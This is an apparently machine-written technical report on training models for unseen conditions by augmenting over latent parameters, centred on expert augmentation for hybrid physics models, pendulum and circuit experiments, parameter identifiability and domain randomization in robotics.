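# Training for unseen conditions by augmenting over assumed latent parameters

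## Latent parameters, training ranges and unseen conditions

Augmentation over latent parameters is a family of methods for training machine-learning models to work under conditions absent from their original data. The user lists the hidden quantities that could change between training and use (the friction of a floor, the angle of a camera, the transmission rate of a disease), picks a range of values for each, and generates extra training data across those ranges. In robotics, one version is called domain randomization, in which a model trains on a simulator whose parameters change at random, usually with each episode or image. Other versions are used for image classifiers, forecasts of physical systems and, more recently, AI agents that call software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes training such agents with noisy text, temporary tool failures and irrelevant extra tools, in place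 of the sensor noise and physical clutter that a robot encounters.

### A pendulum with a hidden frequency

A damped pendulum is a convenient first example because two constants govern its motion. If $\varphi$ is the angle of the pendulum, then

$$\ddot{\varphi} = -\omega_0^2 \sin\varphi - \alpha\,\dot{\varphi},$$

where $\omega_0$ is the natural frequency, which sets how fast the pendulum would swing without friction, and $\alpha$ is the damping factor. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, built forecasting models that receive the first five seconds of a swing and have to predict the motion up to the twentieth second. Nobody tells the model what $\omega_0$ is, so it has to infer the value from the motion. The training pendulums had frequencies between 1.5 and 3.1 radians per second. The test pendulums were slower, between 0.5 and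 1.5.

A small frictionless swing takes $2\pi/\omega_0$ seconds, so the slowest training pendulum completes just over one full swing in the five-second window and the fastest completes about two and a half. At a frequency of 0.5, a full swing takes more than twelve seconds, so the pendulum completes less than half a swing in the window. The same equation still holds, but the part of the model that infers the frequency was trained only on faster pendulums, and the squared error of the forecasts was five or six times as large.

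In *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020) had already distinguished two ways in which a test trajectory can differ from the training ones. The observed values can fall in a different region, as when someone releases the same pendulum from a greater height, or the constants in the equation can differ. The neural networks of the time forecast badly in both cases, on systems that included predator–prey and epidemic models. The study grew out of COVID-19 forecasting, where for one week of July 2020 a model built on epidemic equations had a mean absolute error of 818 on cumulative infections, against 4,155 for the best of six neural networks. The gap was far smaller in two later weeks (514 against 559, and 600 against 728), so the July result probably shows what can happen when conditions change, rather than the usual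 gap between the two kinds of model.

### Notation

Write the data as

$$x = G(z, u).$$

Each training example $x$ consists of an input and its correct answer. The vector $z$ holds the assumed latent parameters. A latent parameter is a quantity that shapes the data but that the model does not receive directly, and "assumed" means that the user has chosen to vary it. Everything else that shapes the data goes into $u$, including the pendulum's starting angle, measurement noise, and any quantity the user forgot or chose not to vary. The generator $G$ is the simulator, equation or learned model that turns chosen latent parameters into training examples. When Wehenkel and colleagues vary only the frequency, $z$ is $\omega_0$, and the damping factor belongs to $u$.

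*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that $z$ usually can't be observed on the real system at test time. A model that needs $z$ as an input may therefore be of little use there, even though whoever runs the simulator knows the value and could supply it during training.

Some generators are known formulas, and others are learned from data. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, used both kinds with image classifiers. Rotation has a known generator, which rotates the original image $u$ by an angle $z$. No formula turns a photograph of a street sign in sunshine into the same sign in snow, so for weather they trained a generative network on two unpaired collections of images, one for each condition. Its latent parameters were eight numbers between 0 and 1. Ranges for learned parameters like these are harder to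 judge, because an engineer can argue about whether a friction coefficient of 0.9 is plausible but has no similar basis for assessing the value of an unnamed parameter.

The latent parameter $z$ follows $p_{\text{train}}(z)$ in the original training data, $p_{\text{test}}(z)$ in the data encountered in use, and $p_{\text{aug}}(z)$ in the synthetic data. The user can choose only $p_{\text{aug}}(z)$ freely. The supports of these distributions, meaning the sets of values that can occur under them, are the training range $Z_{\text{train}}$, the test range $Z_{\text{test}}$ and the augmentation range $Z_{\text{aug}}$. For the pendulum, $Z_{\text{train}}$ runs from 1.5 to 3.1, $Z_{\text{test}}$ from 0.5 to 1.5, and $Z_{\text{aug}}$ from 0.5 to 3.5.

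In the simplest case, the distribution of $z$ changes between training and use, while $G$ and the distribution of $u$ stay the same. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) treats shifts in image data this way. For example, the training images may be mostly blue ellipses and red hearts, while the test images have a different distribution over colour and shape. The paper uses the term "unseen data shift" for cases where the test data contain attribute values that never occurred in training.

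Support only records whether a value can occur, and how often it occurs matters too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it. The density ratio

$$r(z) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(z)}{p_{\text{aug}}(z)}$$

measures this: it is how much more likely a parameter value is in testing than under the augmentation distribution. If both distributions are uniform over the pendulum ranges above, the test density is 1 and the augmentation density is 1/3, so the ratio is 3 throughout the test range. A test value outside $Z_{\text{aug}}$ has no finite ratio, since the denominator is zero.

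### Kinds of test condition

With these ranges in hand, "unseen" splits into cases that call for different remedies.

| Test condition | Pendulum example |
| --- | --- |
| New value inside the training range | $\omega_0 = 2.2$, when no training pendulum had exactly that frequency |
| Outside the training range, inside the augmentation range | $\omega_0 = 1.0$ |
| Outside both ranges (out of support) | $\omega_0 = 5$ |
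| An unlisted quantity changes | $\omega_0 = 2.2$, but with heavier damping than in any training example |

A new value inside the training range is ordinary interpolation. Wehenkel and colleagues used 1,000 training pendulums over an interval 1.6 wide, so on average neighbouring frequencies lie less than 0.002 apart and any new one has close company. (With many latent parameters the neighbours thin out quickly.)

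Augmentation is meant to help with values outside the training range but inside the augmentation range. After the model is retrained on synthetic slow pendulums, a frequency of 1.0 falls within the range of its training data, so the problem becomes interpolation again. This only works if the generator simulates slow pendulums correctly. A pure equation of motion may well do so, but there is no assurance that a generator with a component learned from fast pendulums will.

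A test condition is out of support when its latent parameters lie outside every range used in training. Neither the original nor the synthetic data then contain an example with such values, so the model's behavior depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

With two or more latent parameters, the borders are less obvious because the support is a region in the joint space, not a list of separate intervals. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which, during training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses values that each occurred in training, but never together. The survey calls this combinatorial interpolation, which is considered harder than plain interpolation because the two quantities never varied together in training.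 In this report's terms, the pair lies outside the training range, and drawing friction and gravity independently for the synthetic data would bring it inside the augmentation range. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a test can also extrapolate along one dimension while interpolating along another.

Benchmarks build such tests by withholding some values from training. For the extrapolation test on dSprites, a set of synthetic images of simple shapes, *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) puts every image whose shape is beyond horizontal position 24 in the test set and trains on the rest. This is possible because the dataset contains every combination of its factors. Real photographs are not indexed this way, so it can be hard to tell which kind of test one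 is running.

The last row of the table differs from the others because widening the range for $z$ does not address it directly. Wehenkel and colleagues studied this case by training with damping factors from 0 to 0.3, testing with 0.3 to 0.6, and augmenting over frequency alone. The augmentation still helped, but they found that the benefit shrinks as the shift in damping grows. Their generator at least included damping, but a quantity can also be missing from $G$ altogether, like a loose joint that no simulator parameter describes, and then no draw of $z$ or $u$ reproduces it. Such omissions contribute to what roboticists call the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a model trained in simulation is used in the real world.

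### Two training objectives

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the model and let $\ell(\theta; x)$ be its loss on one example. Averaging over everything except the latent parameters gives the loss at a particular $z$:

$$L(\theta, z) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\ell(\theta; G(z,u))\big].$$

The average objective is to find the weights with the smallest expected loss when $z$ comes from the augmentation distribution:

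$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{aug}}}\big[L(\theta, z)\big].$$

The worst-case objective is to find the weights whose largest loss anywhere in the range is as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{z \in Z_{\text{aug}}} L(\theta, z).$$

Domain randomization normally uses the average objective. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error to collect reward, this means maximizing the average reward. For instance, *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its goal as the average return over a family of simulators, one for each setting of the uncertain physical parameters.

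Suppose model A has a loss of 1 at every frequency, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on nine tenths of the range and 3 on the slowest tenth. With uniform sampling, B is better on the average objective (0.75 against 1), but A is better on the worst-case objective (1 against 3). If the user instead draws half of all samples from the slowest tenth, B's average loss rises to 1.75 and A is better on both objectives. The worst-case losses stay the same because they depend only on where the range ends, whereas the average depends on the whole of $p_{\text{aug}}$.

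Robey, Hassani and Pappas use a slightly different worst case, in which the maximum sits inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{z \in Z_{\text{aug}}} \ell(\theta; G(z,u))\Big].$$

Each image is then paired with its own worst weather, rather than with the single kind that is worst overall. This is at least as strict, because the hardest $z$ may differ between images.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed an objective between the average loss and the maximum loss. It ignores the worst fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations to an input and minimizes the highest loss that remains. For the two models above, with uniform sampling, a $\rho$ of 0.1 discards the tenth of the range where B does badly, so B wins, while a $\rho$ of 0.05 does not discard enough of it and A wins. The user therefore has to decide how much of the range the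 model may fail on, and can discuss that choice with an engineer.

### Three choices and four views

Every user of these methods has to decide which parameters to vary, over what ranges, and how to sample within them.

The choice of parameters depends heavily on the task. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) lists masses, geometries and scaling factors as the usual candidates where motion matters, and textures, lighting and field of view where vision matters. Leaving a parameter out can substantially reduce performance. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), success fell below 70% when training did not include variation in either the soil or the obstacle's properties, and to about 80% when it did not include variation in the camera. The tests were also run in simulation,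 so the ranking of parameters might differ on a real building site.

Ranges usually come from judgement and manual tuning. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees that the real system lies inside them. Wider ranges make the learning problem harder and can produce overcautious behaviour. Ranges for several parameters also interact, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that implausible combinations can make the model insensitive to differences that it should respond to.

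Sampling requires choosing a distribution over the range and deciding when to draw new values. Domain randomization typically draws new parameters for every episode, whereas some older methods from robust control fixed a set of samples at the start. *Physical AI* recommends redrawing each parameter on the timescale at which it actually varies, so the mass of a robot's arm might stay constant for an episode while sensor noise changes at every step. An algorithm can also search for values on which the current model does badly, instead of drawing them at random.

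Researchers disagree about how to make these choices, and their positions fall into four broad views:

- Sample the whole range: decide what is plausible, draw latent parameters at random across all of it, and train on the average.
- Search for the hardest values: spend the training effort on the latent parameters where the current model does worst.
- Fit the range to evidence: use measurements from the real system to choose the augmentation distribution, as in the offline method that *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses.
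- Rely on structure and adaptation: use assumptions about what stays constant when conditions change, as in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025), or detect unfamiliar conditions in use and adjust the model to them, as in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025).

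## The case for sampling the whole assumed range: hybrid physics models

Sampling the whole assumed range is easiest to defend when the generator is mostly a known equation, because the user can generate new data by solving the equation for any parameter value. Wehenkel and colleagues, who ran the pendulum experiment described above, made this case for hybrid models, which combine known equations with a neural network that learns what the equations leave out. Their method, expert augmentation, retrains part of the hybrid model on data generated from physical parameters drawn from a wider range. They tested it on three simulated systems and a real double pendulum, varying one or two parameters in each.

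### The parts of a hybrid model

Suppose an engineer knows the equation of a frictionless pendulum but has no formula for the friction. The frictionless equation is the expert model. It takes the starting state $x$ and the expert parameters $z_e$ (here just the frequency $\omega_0$) and gives an idealized response $y_e$. A neural network, the interaction model, then turns $y_e$ into the motion $y$ that a camera would record. Its parameters $z_a$ describe what the expert model omits, such as this pendulum's damping. In the notation of the previous section, the two models together form the generator $G$, $z_e$ is the assumed latent parameter $z$, and $z_a$ belongs to $u$.

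Nobody measures $z_e$ or $z_a$ directly, so a second network, the encoder, infers them from an earlier recording $(x_o, y_o)$ of the same system. The full forecast is

$$p_{\theta,\psi}(y \mid x, (x_o,y_o)) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\psi(z_a, z_e \mid x_o, y_o)}\big[p_\theta(y \mid x, y_e, z_a)\big],$$

where $q_\psi$ is the encoder and $p_\theta$ is the interaction model. They have separate weights, $\psi$ and $\theta$, and expert augmentation changes only $\psi$.

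Using one encoder for all pendulums is called amortized inference. The alternative is to search for the best-fitting frequency for each new pendulum, which is slower but does not depend on the frequencies in an encoder's training data. Wehenkel and colleagues validated their method only for the amortized case, so their experiments don't show whether augmentation beats fitting each new system directly.

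In their simulated problems, the known and learned parts add up inside a differential equation:

$$\dot y = F_e(y; z_e) + F_a(y; z_a).$$

Here $\dot y$ is the rate at which the system's state changes. For the pendulum, $F_e$ contributes the acceleration $-\omega_0^2 \sin\varphi$, and $F_a$ should learn the friction term $-\alpha\dot\varphi$.

### APHYNITY and the Hybrid-VAE

A flexible enough network can learn the entire motion by itself, leaving the frequency $\omega_0$ in $F_e$ without physical meaning. Changing $\omega_0$ would then not produce a realistic slow pendulum, so augmenting over it would be pointless. Wehenkel and colleagues therefore started from two existing methods that train the network so that $F_e$ explains as much of the motion as possible.

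The first came from Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*. Their method, APHYNITY, looks for the smallest correction that still fits the data:

$$\min_{F_e, F_a} \|F_a\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot y = F_e(y) + F_a(y) \ \text{ on every training trajectory.}$$

The norm measures the size of the correction over the training data. Yin and colleagues proved that the split is unique if the family of physical models is a Chebyshev set, meaning every function has exactly one nearest member in the family. All their test problems satisfy this condition. A neural network can rarely meet the constraint exactly, so training minimizes $\|F_a\|$ plus $\lambda$ times the trajectory error. It raises $\lambda$ step by step, in proportion to the remaining error.

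This formulation covers a single system with fixed constants. For a collection of systems, an encoder has to supply the constants. *MetaPhysiCa* (2023), a study of robustness in physics-informed learning, describes a version in which a recurrent network predicts the constants from the first observations of each trajectory. Wehenkel and colleagues also used a recurrent network for the pendulum.

*Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2021) presents the other method, the Hybrid-VAE. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses each example into a distribution over a few latent numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the example from them. In the Hybrid-VAE, some of those numbers are physical parameters, and the decoder uses them to solve the physical equation. The learned part doesn't have to be an added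 term. It can also be, for example, a network that turns a pendulum's angle into a video.

One penalty in the Hybrid-VAE keeps the full model close to a physics-only version of itself. Two more penalties shape the encoder, which first removes from the recording whatever the physics cannot produce and then estimates the physical parameters from what remains. To train the second step, the method draws random physical parameters, simulates recordings from them using the physics alone, and penalizes the network when it fails to recover the parameters.

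Takeishi and Kalousis reported that their models extrapolate consistently beyond the training distribution. Wehenkel and colleagues call this claim incomplete. They argue that a Hybrid-VAE can generalize to later times and new starting states if it identifies the parameters, but not to new physical parameters, because its encoder is valid only for those in the training set.

### The argument for augmentation

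The pendulum equation holds at 0.8 radians per second just as it does at 2.4, so predicting motion from parameters should stay reliable outside the training range. But the model infers those parameters from motion using an ordinary neural network with no equation behind it. On slow pendulums, the network infers the wrong frequency, and the rest of the model then simulates a pendulum with that frequency quite accurately. In a February 2022 version of the paper, Wehenkel and colleagues reported that the average error in the inferred frequency rose from 6% on familiar pendulums to 66% on slow ones for APHYNITY, and from 3% to 117% for the Hybrid-VAE.

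Expert augmentation uses the reliable route to produce training data for the unreliable one. A predictive model is *exact* on a set of cases if it gives the true conditional distribution for each of them. Let $\Omega$ be the set of observations that the training range can produce, and $\Omega^+$ the set that the augmentation range can produce.

1. Assume that the interaction model is exact on $\Omega^+$, even though it learned from $\Omega$ alone.
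2. The expert model is valid for every $z_e$ in the augmentation range, so the two together generate correct data across $\Omega^+$.
3. The original encoder is at best exact on $\Omega$, so the forecasts of the original hybrid model have no guarantee elsewhere in $\Omega^+$.
4. Retrain the encoder on generated data that covers $\Omega^+$. If training is perfect, the encoder becomes exact on $\Omega^+$, and so do the forecasts, under both training and test conditions.

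The argument depends mostly on its opening assumption, which Wehenkel and colleagues themselves call strong. The 2022 version also states a less obvious condition, that the recording must contain enough information to determine the parameters by itself. If a recording is compatible with two frequencies, the best guess leans towards the more common one, which can differ between training and use. No single encoder is then ideal for both.

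### The algorithm on the pendulum

Expert augmentation starts with ordinary hybrid training on the original pendulums, whose damping factors range from 0 to 0.6. This step uses APHYNITY or the Hybrid-VAE and produces an encoder and an interaction model. The user then picks a distribution for $\omega_0$ that covers both training and test conditions, here uniform from 0.5 to 3.5.

Next comes the synthetic data. Take one training pendulum, released from an angle of 1 radian, and suppose its true frequency is 2.4. The encoder infers its damping code $z_a$ from the recording. The algorithm keeps the starting angle and the damping code, discards the inferred frequency, and draws a new one, say 0.8. It then solves

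$$\ddot\varphi = -0.64\,\sin\varphi + F_a(\varphi,\dot\varphi; z_a)$$

and stores the resulting slow swing together with its label, $\omega_0 = 0.8$. The same procedure runs for every pendulum in the training set. Unlike the original recordings, each synthetic one comes with its true expert parameter.

Finally, the algorithm freezes the interaction model and fine-tunes the encoder on the original data $\mathcal{D}$ and the synthetic data $\mathcal{D}^+$ together:

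$$\min_\psi \; \frac{1}{N+N^+}\sum_{\mathcal{D}\,\cup\,\mathcal{D}^+} \ell(x,y;\theta,\psi) \;-\; \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+} \log q_\psi(z_e \mid x,y).$$

Here $N$ and $N^+$ are the sizes of the two datasets, and $\ell$ is the loss of the original hybrid method. The second term trains the encoder to recover the known parameter, and with the Gaussian encoder in these experiments it amounts to a squared error on $\omega_0$. The freezing matters because the synthetic data contain no new information about friction, only what the interaction model already learned.

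The Hybrid-VAE's own training already draws random frequencies. Wehenkel and colleagues had it draw them from the same range, 0.5 to 3.5, but its error on slow pendulums was still 117%. Those draws train only the last step of its encoder, on frictionless swings, so the step that removes friction had never processed a slow pendulum. Training on complete generated observations, friction included, reduced the error to 11% (and APHYNITY's from 66% to 10%).

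### How plausible is the exactness assumption?

Wehenkel and colleagues defend the assumption from the structure of the model. If the correction is an added term and the system passes through the same range of states as before, what the network learned about friction still applies at new frequencies.

The pendulum experiment meets this second condition almost by construction. Without friction, a pendulum released from rest at a right angle reaches a top speed of $\sqrt{2}\,\omega_0$, and no pendulum in the experiment starts higher. The training pendulums reach speeds of up to 4.4 radians per second, while the test pendulums never exceed 2.1, so the network only has to predict friction at speeds covered in training. If the test had used faster pendulums, with a frequency of 5, their speeds could have reached 7, and the network would have had to extrapolate the friction term. The result therefore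 supports augmentation towards slower systems better than towards faster ones.

The split between physics and network also has to be right, and a good fit on the training range does not show that it is. Suppose the learned correction contains an extra $-\sin\varphi$ that belongs in the physics. The model can still fit every training pendulum perfectly if the encoder outputs a value of $\omega_0^2$ that is too low by 1. If the user then draws $\omega_0$ from 0.5 to 3.5, the synthetic pendulums swing at $\sqrt{\omega_0^2+1}$, or from about 1.1 to 3.6. The augmented data then lacks more than half of the test range, although the user believes it is fully covered.

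Exactness is too much to expect in practice, and the experiments suggest that it isn't necessary. The encoders were several percent off even on familiar pendulums, which suggests that the interaction models were also imperfect, but augmentation still helped. Wehenkel and colleagues reason that synthetic slow pendulums only have to be closer to real slow ones than the original training data are. The argument also assumes that $z_a$ has the same distribution in training and in use, a condition they relaxed in separate tests.

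### Three simulated systems

The second simulated problem is an electrical circuit with a coil, a capacitor and a resistor in series. The expert model covers the coil and the capacitor, and the network learns the effect of the resistor. The third is a reaction–diffusion system, in which two substances spread over a 32 by 32 grid and react with each other. Its expert model covers the spreading, with one coefficient for each substance, and the network learns the reactions.

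| Problem | Expert parameters | Training range | Test range | Augmentation range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | $\omega_0$ | 1.5–3.1 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.5–3.5 |
| Circuit | inductance $L$ | 1–3 | 3–5 | 1–5 |
| | capacitance $C$ | 0.5–1.5 | 1–2.5 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Diffusion | coefficient $a$ | 0.001–0.002 | 0.002–0.004 | 0.001–0.004 |
| | coefficient $b$ | 0.003–0.007 | 0.001–0.1 | 0.001–0.01 |

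The circuit and diffusion problems have 2,000 training examples each. Every problem has 100 validation examples from the training range and 100 test examples from the test range. The circuit models, like the pendulum models, take the first five seconds as input and forecast up to the twentieth, while the diffusion models take the first second and forecast up to the fifth. Uniform sampling can cover the range densely with one or two expert parameters, but Wehenkel and colleagues warn that this may not be feasible with many.

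The results are natural logarithms of the mean squared error, averaged over ten runs, so lower is better and a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7. The February 2022 version has the complete set:

| Problem | Data | APHYNITY | APHYNITY, augmented | Hybrid-VAE | Hybrid-VAE, augmented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | Validation | −2.7 | −3.4 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| | Test | −0.9 | −3.3 | −1.2 | −3.1 |
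| Circuit | Validation | −6.3 | −6.8 | −4.3 | −3.8 |
| | Test | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Diffusion | Validation | −2.9 | −2.7 | −3.4 | −3.3 |
| | Test | 1.0 | −2.9 | 0.9 | −3.5 |

On the pendulum, augmentation divides the test error by about 11 for APHYNITY and 7 for the Hybrid-VAE. On diffusion, it divides the error by about 50 for APHYNITY and 80 for the Hybrid-VAE. In both problems, the augmented models do about as well in the test range as in the training range, as expected from the argument. They also lose little or no accuracy on the validation data.

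These experiments compare augmentation only with no augmentation, not with other ways of distributing the same number of synthetic examples, such as concentrating them on the hardest frequencies. They therefore support covering the range, but provide much less evidence about whether uniform sampling is the best way to cover it. The researchers also knew the test ranges when they chose the augmentation ranges, which users seldom do, and they acknowledge that picking a plausible range will often take a human expert.

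According to the paper's text, augmentation divides the test error by as much as $e^{4.6}$, or about 100. But the largest drop in the table, from 0.9 to −3.5 for the Hybrid-VAE on diffusion, is a factor of $e^{4.4}$, or about 80. Rounding can't explain the difference, since the unrounded drop could be at most 4.5, a factor of 90. The figure of 100 may come from a single run or an earlier set of results, but the effect is large either way.

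The other detail is a very likely misprint in the diffusion ranges. As printed, $b$ goes up to 0.1 in testing but only up to 0.01 in augmentation. With uniform sampling, about nine in ten test systems would then lie outside the augmentation range. Yet after augmentation, the encoders recovered the diffusion coefficients of the test systems to within 2 or 3% on average. That accuracy is hard to believe if they had to estimate values up to ten times larger than any they were trained on. If the test range really ended at 0.01, the augmentation range covered it and the result is ordinary interpolation rather than extrapolation.

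### Why the circuit barely improved

For the circuit, augmentation reduced APHYNITY's test error by a factor of only 1.6. The Hybrid-VAE's error rose slightly, but the change was well within the variation between runs. Even after augmentation, APHYNITY's squared error was about 45 times as large on the test circuits as on the validation circuits.

Wehenkel and colleagues attribute this to poor identifiability, meaning that the data do not easily determine the circuit's parameters. The short recordings are probably one reason. Without resistance or an outside voltage, the circuit would oscillate with a period of $2\pi\sqrt{LC}$ seconds, which is 4 to 13 seconds for the training circuits and 11 to 22 for the test circuits. A five-second recording of a test circuit therefore covers less than half an oscillation.

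Poor identifiability also causes problems earlier, when the hybrid model first learns from the original data. If several combinations of inductance, capacitance and learned correction fit that data equally well, training may settle on a wrong combination whose errors cancel out. When a new inductance and capacitance are drawn, the errors no longer cancel, and the encoder learns from synthetic circuits that do not behave like real circuits with those values.

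The inferred parameters suggest that this earlier damage matters more. According to the February 2022 version, augmentation reduced the average error in $L$ and $C$ on the test circuits from 17% to 5% for APHYNITY and from 25% to 12% for the Hybrid-VAE. The augmented APHYNITY model had a slightly larger error on the validation circuits, 7%, yet its forecasts there were excellent. Errors in $L$ and $C$ therefore can't easily explain the poor test forecasts, and the most likely causes are the resistor and the learned correction.

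One possible cause is a difference between the printed equations for the two systems. The pendulum's friction term is independent of the frequency, whereas the circuit's resistor slows the current at a rate of $R/C$ as printed (textbooks have $R/L$), so the correction depends on one of the expert parameters. The algorithm takes $z_a$ from a real circuit and combines it with a new inductance and capacitance. If $z_a$ encodes the whole rate rather than the resistance, every synthetic circuit keeps the real circuit's rate. This would violate the exactness assumption, though no experiment has isolated the effect.

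The Hybrid-VAE's reported parameter error on the validation circuits rose from 38% in the 2022 version of the paper to about 120% in the final version. The forecast errors that can be compared are the same in both versions, so the revision may have affected only the parameter estimates.

### A real double pendulum

For the test on real data, Wehenkel and colleagues used 21 videos of a double pendulum (one arm hanging from another), which moves chaotically. The pendulum gradually loses energy over each video, which lasts about 40 seconds. They trained on the last 16 seconds, when it moves slowly, and tested on the first 12, when it moves fast. The expert model was the textbook equation without friction.

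The models worked with 200-millisecond clips. The encoder had to infer the starting speeds of the two arms from their starting angles and a partial recording of the first 100 milliseconds, and the model then predicted the angles over the whole clip. The synthetic clips had starting speeds drawn uniformly from −15 to 15 for one arm and −30 to 30 for the other.

The augmented APHYNITY model outperformed both the frictionless equation alone and a neural network without physics on the training, validation and test data. In the fast test clips, augmentation cut the error in the inferred speeds by up to half. Augmentation helped even when the researchers applied it to half-trained hybrid models. The Hybrid-VAE became numerically unstable in training, so they augmented an earlier snapshot. The augmented snapshot outperformed the best version without augmentation.

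The test is harder than the simulated pendulum in one respect, because the fast clips contain speeds at which the network had less opportunity to learn friction. But it is also easier because all the videos show the same pendulum, so no constant in the equation changes between training and testing, and the expert parameters are only starting speeds. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the observed values move to a new region while the equation stays the same. The researchers also set the bounds for the synthetic speeds after plotting the distribution in all three parts of the data, including the test clips. The experiment shows that augmentation can work with real friction and measurement error, over a fifth of a second and in three runs. Whether it works for a real system with an unfamiliar mass or stiffness is still open.

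### Do hybrid models recover the right parameters?

Expert augmentation needs a physical parameter that matches the quantity it is supposed to represent, and accurate predictions do not guarantee this. In *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, Takeishi (2026) trained hybrid models on six tasks and measured both parameter error and prediction error. When the task was to predict pressure in a real wind tunnel, ordinary training gave a physical parameter that was off by 0.70 from the reference value. The best method reduced this error to 0.02, but its prediction error was only about 4% lower.

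APHYNITY's smallest-correction rule does not always help, even when the correction is an added term. In Takeishi's experiments, the rule reduced the error in a damped pendulum's frequency to 0.0004, against 0.02 for ordinary training, but the forecast error was nearly five times as large. For a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force has a linear part $-\alpha v$ and a cubic part $\beta v^3$, the rule gave an error in $\alpha$ of 0.19, against 0.013 for the best methods.

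A short calculation suggests why. The physical model knows only the linear part, so the network should learn the cubic one. Leaving damping aside, the smallest correction over a trajectory has

$$\hat\alpha = \alpha - \beta\,\frac{\int v^4\,dt}{\int v^2\,dt},$$

which differs from $\alpha$ whenever $\beta$ is not zero. The linear and cubic forces always point along the same line, so the linear term can absorb part of the cubic one and make the correction smaller. The pendulum escapes this problem because friction depends on speed and gravity on position. Their overlap, $\int \sin\varphi\,\dot\varphi\,dt$, equals the difference between the cosines of the first and last angles, and does not build up over time. Yin and colleagues' theorem guarantees a unique answer in both cases, but unique does not mean correct. In the circuit, the resistor's effect also overlaps with the known physics, since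 the voltage across the coil and resistor together delivers energy to both. That would bias the inductance, although APHYNITY's error of 6% on the validation circuits suggests that the bias was modest.

Takeishi's own method relies on a different idea of simplicity. If the physical parameter is wrong, the network can often compensate, but perhaps only with finely tuned weights, so that a small change to them ruins the fit. Sharpness-aware minimization, an existing training technique, avoids such solutions. At each step it moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Takeishi moves only the network's weights this way, because a loss that is flat in a physical parameter would mean the data can't determine that parameter. On the pendulum, moving the physical parameters too made the parameter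 error ten times as large.

The technique needs no model-specific penalty, which is its main attraction for hybrids whose learned part does more than add a term. For a pendulum observed through images, one variant reduced the frequency error from 0.12 to 0.05, while a Hybrid-VAE-style penalty barely changed it. On the two simpler tasks, pendulum trajectories and reaction–diffusion, the existing penalties recovered the parameters better. Takeishi also concedes that the method does not necessarily find the correct value without specific assumptions about how the data were generated. The experiments measure parameter recovery and prediction, but not how much a better parameter would improve expert augmentation.

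Other researchers are working on how to tell in advance whether the data can determine the parameters. In *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) study models whose dynamics are known but whose link to the measurements is a neural network. They prove when the true link and the physical parameters can be learned, and give an algebraic method for checking a particular model. A user could run such a check before generating any synthetic data, but it would only show whether the link and parameters can be learned in principle. A short or noisy recording can still leave the parameters uncertain. A standard way to check for this is to refit the model at many fixed values of a parameter, which *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) reports takes substantially more computation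 for hybrid equations than for purely mechanistic ones because of the number of network weights.

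## The case for broad randomization: robot simulators and synthetic priors

Expert augmentation needs a generator that is nearly correct at new parameter values. Robot simulators are seldom that good, because they usually leave out wear, play in the gears and parts that bend, and their rendered images don't look much like photographs. Supporters of broad randomization accept this, but argue that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate if it is varied enough. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that with enough variation, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

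A model trained in one simulated world can rely on anything that stays constant there, such as the colour of the table. If the colour changes with every example, the model has to rely on regularities that hold across all the simulated worlds, and these are more likely to hold in the real world. The user also avoids much of system identification, the slow and error-prone work of tuning a simulator to match a particular machine.

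### Random textures and real photographs

In 2016, Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine trained a quadrotor policy (the rule, here a neural network, that turns observations into actions) in simulated scenes with varied layouts and textures, then used it to steer a real quadrotor around obstacles. According to Tobin and colleagues, that work used about 200 prepared materials, most of them realistic, and started from a network pretrained on real photographs. Tobin's team wanted to know whether crude, artificial textures would be enough for a task that needs precision.

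The task was to find the position of an object on a table from a single camera image. For every training image, the program placed the object and up to ten distractors at random, gave each surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, and changed the lights and the camera. It then rendered the scene and trained the network to predict the object's coordinates, which the simulator provides without manual labelling.

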